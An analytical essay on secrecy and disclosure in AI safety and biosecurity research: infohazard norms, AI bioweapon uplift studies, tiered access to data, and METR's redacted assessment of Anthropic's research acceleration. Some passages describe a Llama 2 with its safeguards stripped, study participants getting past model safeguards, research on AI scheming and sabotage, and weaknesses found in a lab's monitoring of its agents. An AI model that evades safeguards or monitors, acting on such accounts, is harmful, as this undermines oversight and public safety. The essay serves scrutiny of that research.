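The dispute has been sharpest over mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained AI system are doing. Researchers who could read a system's internal reasoning might catch it planning to deceive people. But an engineer who understands why a system works can also design a better one. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere were developing an alternative to the standard design for language models. They tested it with exercises based on "induction heads", a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns that interpretability researchers at Anthropic had studied. The exercises helped the designers identify what earlier alternatives lacked.

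Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded in 2023 that there was no general answer to whether researchers should publish alignment research. They recommended a form of tiered access, in which researchers would first show findings with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organizations, and publish findings with low potential widely.

The recommendation depends on someone being able to recognize dangerous findings, and Conjecture's experience suggests that many findings are not yet very useful. Its main interpretability paper proposed analyzing AI systems in terms of geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual artificial neurons. Leahy and colleagues said this work currently had negligible practical use. Publishing it posed little immediate danger, but such a basic idea might still become useful to developers years later, as Soares had feared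 MIRI's mathematics might.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on the retrospective, strongly agreed with Conjecture that people should publish short experiments quickly. He thought a day's work could often produce something worth a rough blog post. If results are that easy to find, withholding one barely delays competitors, while publishing it saves colleagues from repeating the work.

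### Respecting other people's fears

A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, also covers cases where researchers disagree about what is dangerous. Suppose Ana tells Ben an idea she considers hazardous, and Ben thinks it is obviously wrong. He might see no harm in posting a refutation, but under the proposal he would still keep quiet about the idea.

The argument is that nobody knows whose view of AI is correct, and that the correct one probably looks foolish to most other researchers. If everyone feels free to repeat ideas that only others consider dangerous, some that really are dangerous will spread. Or researchers will anticipate this and confide only in people who already agree with them, leaving each group in an echo chamber. A general promise to respect other people's fears about spreading ideas would let researchers who disagree talk to each other.

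The proposal lets Ben speak freely if he already knew the idea or later discovers it himself. Without this exception, a stranger could forbid him to discuss something he already knew by calling it a hazard. One commenter suggested a more gradual rule, under which Ben would keep quiet for a week if he would otherwise have found the idea in a week. Both versions require Ben to know what he would have thought if Ana had never spoken to him, and the proposal acknowledges that her remark might influence his later research without his noticing.

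This promise seems reasonable between two people, because Ana gets a critic she would not otherwise have had. It is riskier as a norm for a whole field, because the most worried person can silence everyone they tell, including anyone who would otherwise publish a refutation. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's argument had a similar effect on LessWrong.

### The case for publishing by default

At the other extreme, the online essay *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that anyone who knows of a supposed hazard, and strongly suspects that at least one other person knows it too, has a duty to broadcast it after going through some responsible disclosure process with their local government. The essay calls people who follow this rule "infopandoras" and those who keep hazards secret "infohoarders", and says the two would find it very hard to work together.

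A rule that allows publication once one other person knows a finding sets the threshold far too low. A weapon design known to two careful scientists would become available to everyone, and a government might have no defense ready. The rule makes more sense when the other person is an attacker. Conjecture and MIRI think large AI developers, with thousands of skilled employees, are the most likely to misuse a finding. These developers probably rediscover many ideas quickly, but they keep their results secret, so outsiders cannot measure how quickly.

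A more moderate case for openness is that alignment research needs criticism. Researchers cannot yet test their methods on the far more powerful AI systems they worry about, so they rely heavily on argument and are likely to miss flaws that people with different assumptions would see. Even the proposal to respect other people's fears describes isolated groups as one of two outcomes to avoid. However, much of the isolation in AI safety is unrelated to information hazards.

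### Insularity without secrecy

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes AI safety as having largely built its own substitute for academic science. Researchers train in the field's own programs, get money from a small circle of funders, and often publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of at academic conferences. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI.

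Haste is one reason. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn, now head of the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that this is a very long time in the most advanced AI research. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may think there is no time to write papers.

Habit also affects whether researchers publish. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons concerns dangerous information. Friendship can similarly limit who takes part in research. Alex Altair, who was choosing members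 for a new research team, found it much easier to take people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

At AI companies, commercial caution also limits what gets published. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Outsiders cannot tell whether a paper was stopped for this reason or because it was dangerous.

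These causes produce some of the same mistakes as secrecy. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, complained to one another that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored their conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. Withholding a reinvented method would protect nobody, because developers can already read the original. A reviewer from the older field could have pointed out that the method already existed, which suggests that insular researchers may also overestimate how dangerous their discoveries are.

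Insular research can still attract critics later if it is public. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s studies that claimed to teach language to apes. The paper warned that most of the scheming studies came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected dangerous AI soon and might read too much into their results. This criticism was possible because the studies were available to read, while nobody outside Conjecture could examine its secret projects in the same way.

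The remedies differ too. Researchers who are merely in a hurry can post their results immediately and send them to an expert they don't know at the same time. Those who don't know how to write for academics can find a co-author who does. Peer review would help only somewhat, since it is slow and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do it for them. A researcher with a truly hazardous result needs a critic who can keep a secret, preferably one outside their circle of friends. Conjecture's plan for outside reviewers came close to this, but it brought them in only when a project was about to become public, and the people Conjecture had in mind were already prominent in the same small field.

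## Studies of AI and biological weapons published with details withheld

Biosecurity researchers who study AI often publish a study's design and results but withhold its most sensitive parts, a middle course between Conjecture's secrecy and full openness. Since 2023, they have repeatedly published studies this way on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The findings influence proposed laws, so it matters whether outsiders can still find mistakes in the studies.

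Most of these are uplift studies, which test how much a tool, usually a large language model, improves people's performance on a harmful task or a harmless substitute for one. People can already search the internet without a model, so a study needs a comparison group without one to show how much the model adds.

### The 2023 study of released weights

While Kevin Esvelt was privately investigating mirror bacteria, his group published a warning about AI models whose developers release the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours pretending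 to be terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its original safeguards and another that programmers had altered to answer anything.

Participants were supposed to make their bad intentions obvious, and 11 of the 17 consistently did. The group reasoned that Llama's refusals would then resemble those of a future model with reliable safeguards. The original version almost always refused, while the altered one almost always tried to help. No participant learned everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the altered model for whatever participants had missed. It could always supply the answer if asked the right question, but the researchers knew what to ask because they already knew the answers.

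Gopal and colleagues withheld the detailed chat logs and the checklist they used to score participants, and they removed the key facts from a diagram of possible routes to the virus. Readers with a legitimate interest could write to Esvelt for more logs, and the group would consider each request separately.

The study gives good evidence that a developer who releases a model's weights cannot rely on the model to refuse, since removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with about $5 million to train the model. It also concluded that releasing more capable models in future would give many people the means to obtain pandemic viruses. That conclusion requires evidence that a model helps more than a search engine does, which the study could not provide because it had no group that used only the internet.

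A blogger called 1a3orn made the most detailed criticism of this research in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere and a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. An encyclopedia already explains gunpowder, for example, and the main obstacle to an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium. According to 1a3orn, the evidence in a well-regarded policy paper relied on a single earlier experiment with no control group, and newer work continued the pattern. 1a3orn also complained that almost all the papers criticized in the essay had funding from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study of weights too.

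One of the study's authors later agreed, in an online discussion, that a group using only a search engine would have made the work much more rigorous. Without one, the author wrote, the study could not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk. The team had considered one beforehand and decided against it. The author thought the team might still add one, partly because it had not published the routes to the virus, so new participants could not look them up.

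The published design showed the study's main flaw, the lack of a comparison group, even though the logs were withheld. Withholding them did prevent other checks. A skeptic could have recruited people to search the internet for the same information, but could not have scored them against the same checklist. Readers also could not judge whether the participant who "came very close" really had.

### RAND's comparison with the internet

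RAND's 2024 red-team study, in which people played the part of attackers, included a comparison group. Some teams planned biological attacks with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, reports that RAND's study had 15 randomly assigned teams and found no significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time.

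The number of teams alone is enough to show that the study could not rule out a useful amount of help, because fifteen is too few. If eight teams had a model and seven did not, the split most likely to reveal an effect, the models would have had to improve the average plan by about 1.6 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is nearly as large as the difference in average height between men and women.

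RAND did not name the models it tested, so outsiders could not repeat the test on the same models or tell how far those models were behind the best ones available. Since the study found no significant benefit from using them, the names would have been of little use to an attacker.

Both studies are out of date because they tested models far weaker than current ones. A finding that an early model gave little help is almost no evidence about how much help its successors can give.

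### A test with restricted questions

SecureBio, where Esvelt and several of his co-authors worked, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are requests for help with practical problems in virus research, and SecureBio restricts access to them. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the test, explains that the model receives between four and ten statements per question and must identify every true one. A random guess on a question with six statements has a 1 in 64 chance of success. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

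Restricting the questions limits an information hazard, since a collection of hard laboratory problems with their solutions could help someone who intends harm. It also keeps the test useful. Zhang and colleagues used two public tests alongside restricted ones, and a few participants found the public questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one public test and had to ask people not to look at the answers on the other. AI developers can also accidentally train a model on public questions, and a high score may then reflect only memorization.

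Outsiders cannot check whether a restricted question is clear or its official answer is correct. If the test's writers made a common mistake, an expert who knew better would lose the point, and a model that repeated the mistake would gain it. The best remedy is to let virologists with no connection to SecureBio examine a random sample of the questions and publish how many they dispute, which they could do without revealing any questions.

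The most important criticism of the published design is that a model may answer experts' technical questions well and still be of little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask or cannot recognize a wrong answer. Neither the 94 percent figure nor the hidden questions could show whether models help beginners, so researchers had to give models to beginners and observe the results.

### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

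Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the company Scale AI, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based or written problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. They were 4.16 times more accurate with several leading models from 2025 than with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests with expert scores available. The models alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

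Zhang and colleagues withheld the restricted questions, and even the team members who collected the data could not see the answers. But the published method still shows several weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternately with and without a model, while the other 47 typically did one programming task each. The researchers monitored model use on their own platform and could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere. In one difficult virology task, they gave everyone the paper it was based on, which probably made the models look less useful than they would be to someone starting from nothing.

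Even without the restricted material, a reader can see that two of the reported figures seem inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest gain on a single test as roughly fourfold but report an overall gain of 4.16, and an average should not be as large as the largest number in it. The overall figure may be an odds ratio. If beginners without a model got 10 percent of the questions right, multiplying their odds by 4.16 would raise this to about 32 percent, or roughly three times as many correct answers.

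The largest laboratory trial had a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The materials were harmless and the tasks unconnected, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

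Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three main tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). More people with access succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but even this difference could easily be due to chance. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

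Hong and colleagues made much of this easy to check. They registered the trial before it began, registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had access to AI models, and released their code. They also disclosed late changes. After the experiment, but before learning who was in which group, they cut the passing mark for one task to a fifth of the original because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it.

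They also disclosed the trial's main weakness in the article. When choosing its size, they had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore cannot rule out a substantial benefit.

### What the laboratory notebooks showed

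An error in the trial's explanation was harder to find. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them in the laboratory. Sixty participants with AI models requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so it looked as though most had known what to do but lacked the practical skill.

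In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers published a different account, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It reports that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and that their notebooks showed which pieces they had used. In their last attempt, 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

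The correction leaves the trial's main result unchanged, since the same 12 people finished the task, but it changes what the result implies about the future. Better models should help if beginners failed because the models gave bad advice, but might not help much if beginners failed mainly because they were clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 41 percent figure probably overestimates beginners' practical skill, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better in the laboratory.

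Hong and colleagues had reported that the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, so a careful reader could have suspected the problem. But their data and code sections list the registration documents, the analysis plan and the code, not the chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks, so nobody could have counted the 27 mistakes from the listed material. The people who counted them were close to the trial, since staff from both SecureBio and RAND had helped design or run it. Hong and colleagues thank Jon Sanders, who co-wrote the reanalysis, in their article. Participants' privacy might be reason enough not to post the transcripts and notebooks online, even if they contained nothing hazardous.

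The correction took more than eight months to appear. In that time, some people cited the trial as confirmation that practical skill was a strong barrier to misuse.

In most of these studies, critics found the main flaw in the published design. Errors in the withheld data may be more common than this suggests, because outsiders cannot check data they have not seen. In the one case where independent-minded researchers obtained the raw records, they found an important error.

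### Where the results stand now

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two large studies that models may help beginners much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. This is a reasonable summary, but the laboratory evidence is from models available in mid-2025. Current models are considerably more capable, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect a new trial to find a larger benefit.

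The right comparison is also changing, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it would help an attacker more than the models anyone can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) therefore compares an early version of the company's Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3 instead of with the internet alone. Beginners used one of the two models to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial was small and covered a single pathogen, and its results were not statistically significant, so it provides weak evidence of safety. The choice of comparison is sensible, but the danger could still grow large over a series of releases that each add only a little.

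### Tiered access

Esvelt's group offered a simple form of tiered access in 2023 by inviting requests for its chat logs. The weakness is that the group itself decides whether to show the evidence to critics who might embarrass it.

A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of dangerous proteins that evaded the software DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. The researchers, from Microsoft and partner organizations, told the defenders before the public. They used a more independent arrangement for the sensitive data, giving it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organization that works on safeguards for biology. Applicants must pass a vetting process to see the data.

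It made sense to warn the defenders first because they could repair their software quickly. Giving the data to IBBIS resembles Paul Keim's proposal for the botulinum toxin sequence. An author may refuse to give a critic the data to avoid embarrassment, but a separate custodian has much less reason to refuse.

How well outsiders can check the analysis depends on how the custodian treats requests for access. If it approves only defenders who want to improve their software, nobody may ever test whether the original analysis was right. A custodian could publish the number of applications, the number it refused and how long each decision took. Readers could then see whether skeptics were being given access, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from the figures.

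Restricting data also gives less protection if others can reproduce it. *ReproBAIT* (2026) found that withholding a biological AI tool's code does not by itself ensure control of the tool, because AI coding agents with the necessary training resources can rebuild some tools from public descriptions.

### Reviewing a project before, during and after

Tiered access begins once a study has produced something sensitive. RAND's working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, published the same month, is meant to catch problems earlier, as FHI's researchers had recommended in 2019. It calls for project leaders to assess information hazards three times.

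The first assessment accompanies the research proposal. It takes under 30 minutes, and a leader who expects no hazard can skip most of the form. The second takes about an hour and is due eight weeks after the start or at the halfway point, whichever comes first. By then the team should know more about what it is likely to find. At the end, before publication, the team repeats both forms to catch anything unexpected.

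The leader scores the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into one of four risk groups. A low-risk project needs no restrictions. A project with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 falls into the intermediate group, so the team would leave its methods and sensitive data out of the publication. For high-risk work, the team would share results only with selected people who need them. The framework recommends against doing critical-risk research.

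RAND acknowledges that the grid is crude. It can put a probability of 0.01 percent in the same box as one of 1 percent, even though the second implies 100 times as much expected harm. This matters most for unlikely catastrophes, which are what existential-risk researchers study. RAND advises more careful judgment in those cases, and perhaps calculating the expected harm directly.

It is worth spending an hour and a half on forms to notice a hazard before anyone has written the paper. But the main purpose of the review is to decide what to release, and a redaction that passes it could still leave readers unable to check the result. Researchers could also be asked to list on the form which of the study's main claims an outsider could still test after the redactions. For Active Site's trial, the answer would have shown that the explanation for the failures depended on unpublished notebooks.

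### Who decides, and who is left out

RAND's framework allows managers to convene a board of internal and outside experts for difficult cases, but the board only advises, and the research center makes all decisions itself. RAND suggests that institutions consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics, which would at least show outsiders how often managers restrict results. At Active Site, an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had to authorize publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. There is no sign that the funders distorted the article, which reports its weaknesses in detail. Even so, a board that can stop publication should not include people whose employers may benefit from the result.

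A subtler problem is that vetters may already agree with the authors. In the online discussion of the 2023 study, a SecureBio employee said that people in the field base their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that this makes errors hard to correct, since someone may have misunderstood a secret example. Another participant replied that an organization using secret evidence to argue for new laws should pay trusted opponents to examine it. This is a better safeguard than adding another expert who already agrees, and it would cost little compared with an eight-week laboratory trial.

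Maintaining restricted access takes more work than setting it up. Somebody has to read applications, check identities and answer questions for as long as the data remain dangerous, which may be longer than the custodian survives. A custodian needs a named successor and a date for reconsidering each restriction. Otherwise, useful data may become unobtainable because nobody is left to approve requests.

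Vetting also tends to favor people who belong to institutions. A university can confirm that an applicant works there and can discipline one who leaks, but an independent researcher has no employer to do either. In 2023 some of the most useful criticism came from 1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger who would probably have failed any identity check. A custodian could accept a recommendation from someone it has already vetted, though that would mainly help applicants who know such a person.

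For many questions, an outsider does not need to see the data. Active Site has already published its analysis code, so an outsider could modify it and ask whoever holds the notebooks to run the new version. The holder would check that the output revealed nothing hazardous or private, then return only the totals. The number of participants who had used the wrong DNA, for example, could have been reported in one line.

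## METR's 2026 assessments and the evidence AI companies withheld

SecureBio and RAND researchers could correct the explanation of Active Site's laboratory trial because they had access to the participants' notebooks. AI companies have begun to give comparable access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. METR's staff study a company's internal data, then publish what the company allows. In November 2026 they reported that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded them from the published report.

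### The terms of access

Anthropic (2026) wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives independent evaluators "employee-like access" and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. It wants evaluators who own no part of the company and do not depend on it financially.

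METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lists its terms at the top. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

That right matters because a reader who does not know about an omission will assume that the evidence is complete. It also lets METR say when nothing important has been redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

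METR sometimes also judges the redactions. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work and shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. But a company can also leave evidence out of a report from the beginning, so there is no redaction to mark. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not consider whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

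Marking where information has been withheld can create a small attention hazard, as when Soviet readers noticed the missing sentence about reactor poisoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

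Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

Readers can see part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into a single score. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was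 1.4.

Someone with only the index could therefore believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR also had evidence it could not show, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That analysis is probably the part governments need most, because it concerns what will happen next.

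METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of model improvement has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the extra help from AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may fail.

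### The August risk report

METR's access was most useful for checking a claim Anthropic had already made publicly. In August 2026 the company said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

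The understatement mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR could detect the understatement only because it had seen the private wording. An outsider could not have found it by comparing the August statement with METR's November estimate, because the two measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the August report compared research using AI with the same work without it. The November estimate compared the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. If the rate has doubled and would have been 1.2 times the old one without the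 extra help from AI, then AI has multiplied it by about 1.7, so the August statement and the November estimate could both be true.

METR had caught a smaller mistake in the February report, where Anthropic's summary of its staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also criticized the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. It agreed that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence. It said that Anthropic's report did not establish that conclusion.

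### When safety and profit both favor silence

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." MIRI gave much the same reason for its secrecy in 2018, but MIRI had no AI products to sell. For Anthropic, disclosing a fact that helps a rival build powerful AI sooner is both a danger to the world and a commercial loss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave both reasons when defending the redactions. This is a problem even if everyone is honest, because people inside the company may not know which reason persuaded them.

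Outsiders can learn more from cases where concern about rivals would not justify silence, such as the admission that AI's effect might exceed a factor of two. That admission contains no method another developer could copy. It might have encouraged rivals to automate more of their research, but Anthropic had already told them that AI was significantly speeding up its research, and in November it let METR publish an estimate of the overall acceleration. Fear of helping competitors therefore doesn't explain the August wording well. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid suggesting that it had crossed its threshold, or it may just have summarized its own report badly.

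Anthropic also withheld the redacted information from a reader who does not build AI. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted copy of the assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

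Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. A committee of politicians cannot use the evidence to train a better model, so rivals would benefit only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would prevent a leak. If Anthropic refused to share the evidence even under strict safeguards, concern about rivals would be a much less convincing explanation for the refusal.

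To Anthropic's credit, it let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming. But the same conclusion may impress customers and investors, because it means the company's products are improving quickly. The evidence about bottlenecks could have made the company look stronger or weaker, and readers cannot tell which.

The safety reason also assumes that the danger comes mainly from other developers. If it is dangerous for AI to speed up AI research, it is dangerous at Anthropic too, and governments would need good evidence to decide whether to intervene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down. Withholding the evidence may delay Anthropic's rivals, but it also makes it harder for others to judge how urgent his request was. Anthropic had the final say over the redactions, even though it benefits commercially from keeping its lead.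 If it promised to release the evidence after a fixed period, outsiders could eventually check METR's work. The promise would not reveal Anthropic's motive, because both the safety and commercial reasons for secrecy weaken as rivals catch up.

### What an evaluator can vouch for

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had described the difficulty in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Otherwise, Cotra argues, nobody can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

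METR can vouch for facts, such as the wording of a private document or the existence of an internal model, but not for its interpretation of the evidence. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers lose a lot when they can't see data that experts interpret differently, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

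METR also cannot guarantee that it saw everything important. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, nor was it given the chance. METR sometimes tests a company's systems directly. In October 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

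Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. An AI company could write down what staff may tell an evaluator and let someone outside their management settle doubtful cases. Without such rules, an employee who is unsure has a strong reason to say nothing, and the evaluator may never find out what to ask.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Mowshowitz also says that the team had not expected much acceleration, so the acceleration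 finding does not look like evaluators confirming what they already believed. But Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which remains true however well METR behaves.

Anthropic could let a second team, without those social ties, analyze the same hidden evidence and publish its estimate before seeing METR's. If one team estimated 1.2 and the other 2.5, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without much being revealed to rivals. This is a form of tiered access, and as usual, each new recipient might leak. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through a system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it described both as near-misses.

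All of these arrangements need the company's consent. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which it could do without Anthropic's consent.
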